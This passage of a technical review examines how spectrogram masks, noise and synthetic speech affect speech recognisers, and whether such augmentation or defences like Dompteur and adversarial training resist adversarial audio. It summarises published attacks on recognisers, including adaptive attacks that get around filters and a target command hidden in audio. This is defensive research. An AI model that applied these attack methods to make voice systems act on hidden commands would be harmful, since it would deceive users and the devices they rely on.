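A program that removes part of a spectrogram has to fill the gap, and what it uses may matter. SpecAugment uses the average value. Oglic and colleagues use white noise, reasoning that the model can't learn anything from it because it carries no information about the words. Lu and Li (2024), in *Sample-Adaptive Data Augmentation with Progressive Scheduling*, use ordinary masks alongside SpecSub, which overwrites a stretch of the recording with an earlier stretch and so leaves a natural spectrum in the wrong place.

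Flynn and Ragni (2024) compare masks with noise in *Self-Train Before You Transcribe*, where they adapt a recogniser to each recording just before the final transcription. The model produces a first transcript, which may be wrong, then trains to produce the same transcript from an altered copy of the recording. They started with a model trained on 58,000 hours of podcasts and tried several alterations. The table gives word error rates on the test sets.

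| Alteration | TED talks | Company earnings calls | Dinner parties | Podcasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 6.2% | 18.3% | 86.5% | 14.5% |
| None (adapting to the plain recording) | 6.1% | 17.4% | 100.0% | 15.0% |
| Random noise across the spectrogram | 5.9% | 19.2% | 97.3% | 18.5% |
| Frequency masks | 5.8% | 14.9% | 59.4% | 14.2% |
| Random rectangles removed | 5.8% | 14.5% | 56.9% | 37.9% |

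Frequency masks were the only alteration that helped on all four sets. Without any alteration, the model learned to output nothing for the dinner party recordings, because its first transcripts left out most of the words and it then trained on them. Masks prevented this, but added noise mostly didn't.

The model tested on dinner parties had also trained on dinner-party recordings, so the results don't show whether masks or noise prepare a model for unfamiliar kinds of recordings. Flynn and Ragni chose the settings for every alteration using TED talks, and they attribute the failures of noise and rectangles to settings that didn't suit the other recordings. Instead of filling the masks with noise, they added noise to the entire spectrogram, which left no part of the speech untouched. Their results therefore don't conflict with Oglic and colleagues' success with noise-filled filters.

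### Synthetic, vocoded and enhanced speech

Synthetic speech is another artificial addition to training data. In *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2025), Koch, Zeyer and colleagues added as much synthetic speech as there was real speech in LibriSpeech, which lowered WER on the harder test recordings from 5.33% to 4.44%. The synthetic speech included sentences that weren't in the original recordings, so the recogniser may have gained more from the new text than from the new sounds.

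Ibaraki and Chiang worked with four languages that had between 48 minutes and about five hours of recordings each. They generated new sentences by replacing words and had a synthesiser read them. They also had it read the original sentences unchanged, but this was not the best choice in any of the languages, which is some evidence that artificial voices are of little use without new words.

Training on synthetic sentences containing randomly chosen words also made the recognisers insert 18% more consonants that nobody had spoken. Ibaraki and Chiang argue that this happened because synthetic recordings contain no breaths or background sounds, so the model gets less practice at outputting nothing in response to them. With SpecAugment added, the model inserted 11% fewer consonants than the original model, possibly because SpecAugment's masks force it to use a longer stretch of sound before it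 outputs anything.

These synthesisers are designed to sound natural, so the results provide little evidence about noise-vocoded speech, which listeners can follow even though it has lost its pitch and fine detail. To test transfer, researchers could train a recogniser on speech vocoded with 8 and 16 channels, then test it on four-channel vocoded speech, sine-wave speech and real whispers. If gaps in the training data cause the failures, the recogniser should improve on four-channel speech and perhaps on whispers, which sound similar to vocoded speech. A large gain on sine-wave speech would be more surprising, because its three pure tones share almost nothing with bands of noise except the slow changes that carry the words.

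The same design could be used to study enhancement artefacts. De Oliveira and colleagues found that cleaning up noisy speech made it harder for Whisper and Parakeet to transcribe, and suspected that the models' training data had contained too few such artefacts. Fine-tuning Whisper on the output of four of the five enhancement systems they had available, then testing it on the fifth, would show whether the model improves on enhanced speech in general or only on the output of those four systems.

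None of the speech studies described here trains a recogniser on a broad family of unnatural spectra and tests it on families left out of training. Aurora-4 comes closest, but its only test distortions are noise and changes of microphone.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Researchers have run this kind of experiment much more thoroughly with images. In *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Geirhos and colleagues trained image classifiers on photographs with one kind of distortion and tested them on others. The networks consistently beat people on the exact distortion they had trained on, but did extremely badly on the rest. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, didn't make a network robust to another kind of random pixel noise that looks nearly the same to a person.

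Training on one distortion can also make a model worse at handling others. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin and colleagues (2019) found that adding random noise to training images helped classifiers handle distortions that affect fine detail (high spatial frequencies), but made them worse on distortions that affect broad areas of an image, such as fog and reduced contrast. A plausible explanation is that noise trains a network to rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns, so it still depends on a particular part of the spectrum. Yin and colleagues got better results across distortion types with a more varied set of alterations.

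In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) examined how much of the apparent robustness from such varied alterations arises because the training alterations resemble the test distortions. They measured this similarity using the features a network computes from each, and found that networks did better when the match was closer. Several well-regarded methods lost much of their advantage on a new test built from distortions unlike those in the standard one.

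All three studies favour coverage, but images are an imperfect guide to speech. Frequency in an image describes how finely brightness varies across space, which has nothing to do with pitch or formants. Speech also unfolds over time and forms words, so a recogniser can use the rest of a sentence to recover what a mask has hidden, while an image classifier has no equivalent of grammar to use. I expect transfer to be somewhat easier in speech for this reason, although Oglic and colleagues' results with SpecAugment are not encouraging.

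### When the mask hides the answer

A masked recording still contains enough evidence to transcribe most words, because speech sounds usually differ from each other in several ways. But some distinctions depend on a single cue, which a mask can remove.

Ibaraki and Chiang sorted their recognisers' errors by type to look for this effect. In Kakabe, a language of Guinea that uses pitch to distinguish words, SpecAugment lowered WER from 47.8% to 45.7% but increased tone errors by 4%. Across two other languages, it increased errors in palatalisation (a change to a consonant made by raising the tongue) by 7%. Both features are rare in the training data, and according to Ibaraki and Chiang, each depends on essentially one acoustic property. Errors in stress, which involves loudness, length and pitch together, fell by 5%.

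Tone errors rose by only about 20 from 488 (4%), and palatalisation errors by about five from 69 (7%). Neither increase is statistically significant. It is also unclear what the masks hid, because the researchers applied them to features that wav2vec 2.0 had already computed from the waveform, and a band of those features needn't correspond to a band of frequencies. Tone errors did rise at all four mask lengths tested, from 60 to 200 milliseconds, but the rise was no larger with longer masks.

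Adding the synthetic sentences with randomly chosen words reduced tone errors by 9% compared with SpecAugment alone. Random choice makes rare words more common, and in Kakabe this raised the share of sounds marked for tone by 38%. A second way of generating sentences, which left that share unchanged, didn't reduce tone errors. If this holds up in larger tests, masking does the most damage where training data is already scarce, and adding examples can undo that damage. Anyone who judged the methods by WER alone would miss this, and a linguist studying tone might choose the wrong method.

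### Too much of a good thing

*Data augmentation using prosody and false starts to recognize non-native children's speech* (2020) reports that doubling a training set with SpecAugment copies improved recognition, while quadrupling it gave worse results. Copies with altered prosody, such as changes of speaking rate, kept helping as their number grew. The masks in that experiment covered mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which describe the overall shape of the spectrum. Blanking one coefficient slightly blurs the whole spectrum rather than removing part of it, so the result is evidence against adding too many masked copies, not against unnatural spectra in particular.

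The right amount of masking may differ between recordings and change during training. Lu and Li use fewer masks on recordings that are hard for the model and more on those that are easy, and apply this rule more often as training goes on. On the harder LibriSpeech recordings, with 100 hours of training data, a model without augmentation had an error rate of 26.82%. SpecAugment reduced it to 23.34%, and their method to 21.46%. Most of the extra gain depended on starting from a model partly trained with ordinary SpecAugment, since using their method from the start reduced the error rate only to 23.12%.

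Even well-chosen alterations can make recognition of ordinary speech less accurate. Training on Oglic and colleagues' altered copies raised the error rate on clean speech from the original microphone from 1.96% to 2.54%, a 30% increase. In the meetings, the error rate on headset recordings rose from 26.4% to 29.5%. Whether the alterations are worthwhile depends on where people will use the recogniser. They plainly aren't for dictation with a headset, but for a device on a meeting-room table, a loss of three points is small next to a gain of 26 points.

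### Learning each distortion separately

A model can also do well on every distortion in its training data without learning to generalise. Oglic and colleagues warn that a network trained on a limited library of noises may memorise them and learn to subtract each one. They therefore generate fresh random noise, which they also add to simulated echo.

Oglic and colleagues tested whether their model had learned something broader by applying their own filters, noise and echo to the test recordings and averaging the model's predictions over 40 altered versions of each. Its error rate rose from 10.26% to 11.64%. The error rate of the model trained on matching noises and microphones rose much more, from 7.80% to 10.90%, and they infer that their own model might be the better choice for unfamiliar noise. I'm not convinced, because the comparison favours their model, which had trained on these alterations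 when the other hadn't, and the other model still made fewer errors.

Research on recognising who is speaking, rather than what they say, hints at how a network might learn to handle each distortion separately. *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Robust Speaker Verification* (2024) trained a network to describe a voice without revealing how the recording had been altered. This worked better than ordinary augmentation on types of alteration left out of training. But the descriptions still contained traces of the alterations, which, according to the paper, limited how well the network coped with more complex conditions. If a speech recogniser's internal features also record which distortion is present, the recogniser can apply a separate remedy to each distortion it was trained on and have none for a new one.

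In a decisive experiment on speech, researchers would train the same recogniser several times on equal amounts of data, using ordinary recordings, white noise, random filters without noise, masks, or a mixture of the three distortions. They would test every copy on vocoded speech, enhancement artefacts, real whispers and distant microphones, and on ordinary speech to see whether the training had made recognition of it worse. Following Mintun and colleagues, they would also measure in advance how similar each test distortion was to each kind of training. If the gains shrank steadily as similarity fell, coverage would explain most of them. If the copy trained only on filters improved on both distant microphones and whispers, that would be much better evidence for redundancy than anything in the present literature on Aurora-4.

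## Whether augmentation protects against adversarial audio

Training on noisy or filtered copies of recordings lowers a recogniser's average error, but an attacker looks for the worst case, so this training might or might not make attacks much harder. Some researchers have tested whether ordinary noise in the training data gives any protection. Others have designed the training to resist attacks, by removing sounds that people can't hear or by adding adversarial audio.

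### Ordinary noise in the training data

In *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) compared four recogniser designs from the SpeechBrain toolkit. They trained each design on 100 hours of clean LibriSpeech recordings in three ways: without augmentation; with additional copies slowed down or speeded up by 5%; and with these speed changes plus background noise and, for a tenth of the files, reverberation.

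One of the four designs, wav2vec 2.0 with a CTC output, had been pretrained on much more speech. Two were encoder-decoder models that differed in their tokens and language models. The fourth was a transformer, a network built mainly from attention layers.

The researchers then ran 300 targeted attacks on each of the 12 trained models, using Carlini and Wagner's method. They had full access to every model and computed each attack on the model they were testing. An attack succeeded if the model output the chosen sentence exactly within 3,000 steps. The last column of the table compares the peak level of the added sound with that of the speech, so a lower figure means the attacker needed a louder sound.

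| Design | Augmentation | WER in noise | Successful attacks | Added sound, dB below speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | None | 5.4% | 100% | 35.4 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Speed | 5.1% | 99.6% | 29.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Speed, noise, reverberation | 5.1% | 100% | 35.4 |
| Encoder-decoder 1 | None | 19.5% | 88.3% | 27.2 |
| Encoder-decoder 1 | Speed | 20.0% | 86.0% | 27.5 |
| Encoder-decoder 1 | Speed, noise, reverberation | 11.5% | 74.0% | 23.9 |
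| Encoder-decoder 2 | None | 21.1% | 98.3% | 42.0 |
| Encoder-decoder 2 | Speed | 20.0% | 99.6% | 41.1 |
| Encoder-decoder 2 | Speed, noise, reverberation | 14.4% | 96.0% | 37.7 |
| Transformer | None | 19.9% | 100% | 56.3 |
| Transformer | Speed | 19.5% | 100% | 54.5 |
| Transformer | Speed, noise, reverberation | 18.9% | 100% | 54.9 |

Pizzi and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that "across the board" the models trained with noise were more robust to attack. The attack success rate on the first encoder-decoder fell from 88.3% to 74.0%, and with 300 attacks on each version, the 95% confidence interval for the fall is roughly 8 to 20 percentage points. The fall from 98.3% to 96.0% on the second could easily be chance, although the attacker needed a sound about 4 dB louder. Every attack on the transformer still succeeded, with a sound only 1.4 dB louder, and wav2vec 2.0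 was as vulnerable as before. Elsewhere in the paper, Pizzi and colleagues themselves describe the improvements for the transformer and wav2vec 2.0 as minor.

The wav2vec 2.0 model trained with speed changes alone gave the strangest result. Attackers needed a sound almost 6 dB louder, a bigger effect than noise had on any design, but the benefit disappeared when the researchers added noise and reverberation to the same speed changes. There is no obvious reason for this. Pizzi and colleagues report one trained model for each setting, and two copies of a network that start from different random values may differ by several decibels. If they do, the 6 dB result may be due to chance, and so may some of the 3 or 4 dB gained by the encoder-decoders. Running 300 attacks on one copy gives a good estimate of that copy's vulnerability, but not of how much the training method helps.

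Even when a targeted attack failed, the transcript wasn't necessarily right. Across all 300 attacks on the first encoder-decoder trained with noise, the output had an average WER of 14.9% against the attacker's sentence. Only 26% of the attacks failed, so the failures must have averaged about 57%, and many of them therefore contained a good part of the attacker's sentence. Pizzi and colleagues don't report how many of the speaker's own words survived.

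The recogniser's design affected its resistance to attacks far more than augmentation did. Without augmentation, the first encoder-decoder and the transformer had almost the same error rate in noise, but the attacks on the transformer used sounds 29 dB quieter and first succeeded after an average of 19 steps instead of 454. This suggests that errors in noise and vulnerability to attacks are not linked, although augmentation helped most against attacks in the two designs where it also helped most with noise.

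### Why errors in noise imply errors nearby

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives a geometric reason to expect some link. The paper is about image classifiers, but its argument applies to any input that is a long list of numbers.

Treat a recording of $n$ measurements as a point in a space with $n$ dimensions. Suppose that the model transcribes this recording correctly and that all its errors lie beyond a flat boundary at distance $d$. Now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to each measurement. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the recording across it, and that part is also Gaussian with standard deviation $s$. The error rate in noise is therefore

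$$\mu=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The noise as a whole is far larger than the part that matters, because all $n$ measurements contribute to its size. Its typical length is $s\sqrt{n}$, so it is longer than the distance to the boundary by a factor of

$$\frac{s\sqrt{n}}{d}=\frac{\sqrt{n}}{-\Phi^{-1}(\mu)}$$

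One second of audio at 16,000 measurements a second gives $\sqrt{n}\approx126$. If the noise causes errors 1% of the time, $d$ is 2.33 times $s$, and the boundary is about 54 times closer than a typical sample of the noise. An attacker who changes the audio directly toward the boundary can therefore use a sound 54 times smaller than the noise, or 35 dB quieter. The same calculation gives the following distances for other error rates.

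| Error rate in noise | Distance to the boundary | Smallest harmful sound, relative to the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 $s$ | 40 dB quieter |
| 1% | 2.33 $s$ | 35 dB quieter |
| 0.1% | 3.09 $s$ | 32 dB quieter |
| 0.001% | 4.26 $s$ | 29 dB quieter |

Cutting the error rate a thousandfold, from 1% to 0.001%, moves the boundary outwards by only about 5 dB. Training on noise could therefore make a recogniser much more reliable in that noise but only slightly harder to attack. Very low error rates are also hard to reach. When Ford and colleagues trained a classifier on noisy photographs, it got 99.9% of the training images right in that noise but only 77.5% of new ones.

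This picture is idealised. Real boundaries curve, and background noise is rarely Gaussian. A transcript also contains many words, so the nearest error may be one misheard word, while an attacker's chosen sentence is probably much further away. The argument also depends on the correct answer staying the same in noise, but loud noise can drown out a word so completely that nobody could recover it.

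For images, the flat boundary was a good approximation. Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a classifier got 1% of noisy copies of each image wrong, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to what the formula predicts. Training on noise and adversarial training each increased both the noise a classifier could tolerate and the distance to the nearest error. Training on noise increased the tolerance more than adversarial training did, but increased the distance less.

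They also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape. If the model gets a share $\mu$ of many noisy copies of one input wrong, with $\mu$ below one half, the median distance from these copies to the nearest error is at most $-s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. A flat boundary reaches this limit, so it is the best a defender can hope for at a given error rate. The limit applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean recording they came from. Making fewer errors in noise raises the limit on robustness, but the model may still fall well short of it.

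This may explain why the evidence on speech is uneven. In Olivier and Raj's tests, Whisper small was much more robust to white noise than a SpeechBrain model but almost equally vulnerable to attack. If both models had flat boundaries, an attacker should have needed a louder sound to fool Whisper. Its boundary may instead bend close to the recording in a few directions that random noise almost never takes but a search can find. The transformer that Pizzi and colleagues tested could have a similar boundary.

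Ford and colleagues suggest using noise to check proposed defences. Several published defences for images had appeared to work only because they disrupted the gradients that attackers follow, and none of them made a classifier better at handling Gaussian noise. A developer could easily run the same check on a speech recogniser. Passing it wouldn't establish much, since Whisper does well in noise and still fails under attack. Failing it would be stronger evidence that a defence doesn't work, but not quite conclusive, because Ford and colleagues found one adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits that resisted small attacks without improving in noise.

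### Removing what people can't hear

Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *DOMPTEUR*, accept that attackers will always find some way to fool a recogniser, so they try to make the attacks audible instead. They reason that if a recogniser receives only sounds that people can hear, an attacker has to change something people can hear. This applies the different-cues view by narrowing the difference between the cues the model uses and those listeners use.

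Their system, named after the French word for a tamer, is a modified version of Kaldi, an open-source toolkit for hybrid recognisers. It filters the sound in two ways. A band-pass filter keeps only frequencies between 200 and 7,000 hertz. A second filter relies on masking, the effect by which a loud sound makes quieter ones inaudible if they are close to it in frequency or time. For each moment $t$ and frequency $k$, a standard model of hearing gives a threshold $H(t,k)$, below which people can't hear a sound. The program deletes every part of the spectrum $S$ that doesn't exceed the threshold by more than a margin $m$:

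$$S'(t,k)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } S(t,k)\le H(t,k)+m\\ S(t,k) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With a margin of 0 dB, the filter removes only what the hearing model classes as inaudible. Larger margins also remove faint sounds that people can hear. Eisenhofer and colleagues trained the recogniser from scratch on filtered speech and kept the filters on during testing. Dompteur therefore goes beyond augmentation, because it also filters every recording the recogniser receives in use. The researchers didn't attack the retrained model with its filters off, so their results don't show how much protection the training alone gives.

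Dompteur loses little accuracy at a margin of 0 dB. On newspaper sentences read aloud, standard Kaldi had a WER of 5.90%, compared with 6.10% for Dompteur at 0 dB and 7.83% at 14 dB. The band-pass filter alone lowered the WER to 5.55%, but this is weak evidence that such a filter improves recognition. The difference is roughly 20 words, and the researchers used test-set scores to pick the best of many frequency ranges and the best of three training runs.

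They also tested standard Kaldi on speech without its inaudible parts, and its error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74%. Either it had relied on sounds that people can't hear, or the gaps that filtering left in the spectrum were too unlike its training data. Retraining fixed the failure, whichever the cause. The retrained model did almost as well on unfiltered speech (6.33%), so it had learned not to depend on the inaudible parts even when they were present.

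#### An attacker who knows about the filters

In the main test, Eisenhofer and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of Dompteur, including the filters, and set no limit on the loudness of the added sound. The attacker's program worked only on changes that the filters would not delete. The goal was to make Dompteur transcribe 50 recordings, each about five seconds long, as "send secret financial report". The researchers ran each attack at four step sizes and kept the quietest successful result. The SNR in the table is an average over 16-millisecond segments of the successful attacks.

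| Recogniser | Successful attacks | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, ordinary attack | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Kaldi, attack hidden below the hearing threshold | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 0 dB | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 9 dB | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 14 dB | 0 of 50 | none succeeded |

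The paper's main result is that the attacker had to make the added sound an average of 24.33 dB louder. This is the difference between the hidden attack on Kaldi (8.71 dB) and the attack on Dompteur with a margin of 12 dB (−15.62 dB). The Dompteur figure comes from two successful attacks, at a setting that Eisenhofer and colleagues estimate raises WER by at least 1.82 percentage points. With a margin of 0 dB, where the recogniser loses almost no accuracy, every attack succeeded and the added sound was only about 5 dB louder than in the hidden attacks on Kaldi.

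The larger margins still offer substantial protection. At −15.6 dB the added sound has about 36 times the power of the speech, so anyone nearby would hear mostly noise. The attacks also rarely succeeded, although testing 50 recordings with one target sentence can't rule out success at a margin of 14 dB. Results were similar when the attacker started from music or birdsong, with 3 of the 50 attacks on music and 5 of the 50 on birdsong succeeding at a margin of 12 dB.

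Narrowing the frequency range alone did much less. With the hearing filter off and the audio limited to 300 to 3,000 hertz, the attacker put the changes into the remaining frequencies and still succeeded on 11 of 20 recordings, compared with 18 of 20 when the range extended to 7,000 hertz. The successful attacks were hardly any louder, with an SNR of 7.3 dB compared with 7.8 dB for the wider range.

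#### What listeners heard

To find out whether people noticed the attacks, Eisenhofer and colleagues had 355 people, recruited online, rate the sound quality of short clips from 0 to 100. There were two clips each of speech, music and birdsong, and each came in six versions: the original, a deliberately poor version, one with an attack on standard Kaldi, and three with attacks on Dompteur, at margins of 0, 6 and 12 dB. The researchers left out anyone who couldn't tell the original from the poor version.

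They report that listeners could easily distinguish the attacks on Dompteur from both the original clips and the attacks on Kaldi. Their statistical models, which included the version of the clip and a few details about the listener, explained 82% of the variation in ratings for speech, 76% for music and 69% for birdsong. These percentages make the result look stronger than it is, because listeners were bound to rate the original and the deliberately poor version very differently, and that difference alone would explain a good part of the variation.

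Comparing six versions of a clip side by side also makes differences easier to hear than in everyday use. The listeners rated quality without transcribing anything, so the test doesn't show whether they could still make out the original words. It does support the paper's main claim, that Dompteur makes attacks audible. How much that helps depends on whether anyone is there to hear them, since a voice assistant will act on a noisy command as readily as a quiet one.

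### Training on the attacks themselves

In a common version of adversarial training, the model trains on each recording both with and without the most harmful change that a search can find:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\ell_\theta(x,y)+\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell_\theta(x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

A full search for every recording at every step of training would be very slow. The fast gradient sign method approximates it with a single step:

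$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell_\theta(x,y)\big)$$

This moves every number in the input by exactly $\varepsilon$, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss.

#### Better recognition in ordinary noise

*Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition* (Sun, Yeh and colleagues, 2018) used adversarial examples to improve recognition of ordinary noisy speech, not to resist attackers. The model trained on the noisy version of Aurora-4 and, after each batch of recordings, on copies with adversarially altered spectrograms.

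The average WER fell from 11.05% to 9.49%. Most of the improvement was on the hardest recordings, noisy speech from other microphones, where WER fell from 18.11% to 14.75%. On clean speech from the original microphone, WER rose slightly, from 3.21% to 3.51%. The method also helped on CHiME-4, a collection that includes speech recorded in buses, cafés, streets and pedestrian areas, where WER on real recordings fell from 30.55% to 28.82%.

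To check whether the direction of the adversarial changes mattered, the researchers also moved every number up or down at random by the same amount. In this comparison, a second model trained on clean speech guided the first. The average error rate was 9.70% without altered copies, 9.48% with random changes and 8.50% with adversarial ones. The adversarial changes therefore reduced the error rate more than five times as much as the random ones.

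The missing-data view doesn't easily explain this result. The training set already contained plenty of noisy speech of the kind in the test, and the altered copies added no new voices, rooms or background noises. The model still improved when the program chose the changes according to the model's errors. So some of its mistakes on noisy speech must have come from how it used its training data. Sun and colleagues didn't attack the resulting model, so their experiment provides no direct evidence about security.

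#### Training on speech without its faint components

Abdullah and colleagues had fooled recognisers by removing the faintest components of speech, and they ran a small test of whether training on such audio would help. They trained models to recognise ten keywords. For five of the models, they generated training audio without any component weaker than a set share of the strongest. They tested each model on 20 ordinary recordings of each keyword.

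| Removal threshold in training | Accuracy on ordinary recordings |
|---|---|
| No removal | 85% |
| 2% | 78.6% |
| 4% | 70.2% |
| 8% | 57.2% |
| 16% | 47.4% |
| 32% | 37.8% |

The models became somewhat less sensitive to the removal, but even the mildest setting reduced accuracy on ordinary recordings by more than six percentage points.

Abdullah and colleagues call this adversarial training, but they fixed each threshold in advance instead of searching for the changes that would most harm the model as it learned, so their method is closer to augmentation with unnatural spectra. If the models trained only on altered audio, as the paper's description suggests, the lack of ordinary speech may explain part of the loss in accuracy. Mixing the two might have preserved much of it. Dompteur's training removed faint sounds too, yet its error rate on unfiltered speech was only slightly higher than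 standard Kaldi's.

The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from the test. They counted an attack as failed if it changed the waveform by more than a GSM phone call would, although people might still have understood the recording. A model could therefore appear to resist attacks that had fooled it, even when the speech was still intelligible.

#### Filters chosen by an attacker

A closer match to the question of unnatural spectra comes from 2026, although the models in that work classify short sounds and don't transcribe sentences. Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, let the attacker adjust the strength of each frequency band, as with the sliders on a graphic equaliser. If $x_{k,t}$ is the energy in band $k$ at time $t$, the altered spectrogram is

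$$x'_{k,t}=h_k\,x_{k,t},\qquad 1-\varepsilon\le h_k\le 1+\varepsilon$$

Each setting $h_k$ stays the same for the whole recording, so the attacker controls only 64 or 128 numbers, depending on the model. An attacker who can alter the waveform controls 16,000 numbers a second. The researchers attacked two kinds of model on three tasks: recognising 35 spoken words, 50 kinds of environmental sound, and musical instruments.

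All the models had been trained with SpecAugment, which hides random frequency bands, but even small values of $\varepsilon$ made them much less accurate. On spoken words and environmental sounds, a gradient-guided search for filters did significantly more damage than trying filters at random. Training with randomly hidden bands evidently didn't make the models robust to filters chosen by an attacker. Dettmer and colleagues didn't compare these models with ones trained without SpecAugment, so it may still have helped a little.

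Training one of the two kinds of model on the attacker's filters made it considerably more accurate under attack on all three tasks, even when the filters in training were mild. Accuracy declined when the attacker could use stronger filters than those in training. The models also lost a little accuracy on unaltered recordings, and training took up to ten times as long on the larger datasets.

Dettmer and colleagues reran their attack on the retrained models, which makes the improvement more credible. But they tested only the type of attack they had trained on, so the models may have learned to cope only with equaliser settings. They also did not measure how the filters affected listeners. At $\varepsilon=1$ the attacker can delete the recording by setting every band to zero, and no model could be expected to withstand that.

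### When the attack ignores the defence

How well a defence seems to work can depend almost entirely on whether the attacker takes it into account. Eisenhofer and colleagues also ran the hidden attack on Dompteur without adapting it to the filters. Every attempt failed because the filters removed the inaudible sounds in which the attack was hidden. When they adapted the attack, it succeeded on all 50 recordings at a margin of 0 dB.

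The same doubt applies to low-pass filters, which *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* proposes as a possible defence for Whisper. Liao and colleagues tested one on Whisper small against attacks they had computed without the filter. It reduced the WER from 61.1% to 16.3% under a PGD attack, and from 77.7% to 39.2% under a stronger attack. These reductions probably overstate the protection, because an attacker who knew about the filter could leave the high frequencies alone and change the rest, as the attacker did with Dompteur.

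Liao and colleagues tested their adversarially trained Whisper models in the same way, with attacks computed on the original model. The table gives word error rates on LibriSpeech, with the lowest and highest among four versions of the training.

| Attack | Original model | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7–5.9% |
| One fixed sound that silences Whisper | 99.5% | 5.9–6.1% |
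| PGD | 61.1% | 8.1–9.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 77.7% | 16.2–17.0% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.8% | 30.3–39.1% |
| Altered speech rebuilt with a vocoder | 75.4% | 67.2–71.3% |

Like PGD, MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM add a sound to the waveform, but they refine the gradient search. VMI-FGSM is also designed to transfer better from one model to another. It did little more damage than MI-FGSM on the original model, but caused about twice as many errors or more on the retrained ones. The low error rates under PGD are therefore partly due to how poorly those attacks transfer.

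The retrained models still failed on the rebuilt speech, although ten volunteers transcribed the attacked recordings with a word error rate of 5.47%. Because people had little trouble understanding the recordings, they count as adversarial despite the rebuilding. The attack also still worked after re-recording. When the researchers played 100 of the recordings through a loudspeaker and recorded them again with smartphones, the recogniser's error rate was 78.2%, compared with 7.5% for unaltered speech played in the same way.

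A good defence must withstand several types of attack, including new attacks computed against the defended model, but none of these experiments tested both requirements. Pizzi et al. and Dettmer et al. computed new attacks on each trained model but used only one type. Liao et al. used several types but never computed new attacks against a retrained model.
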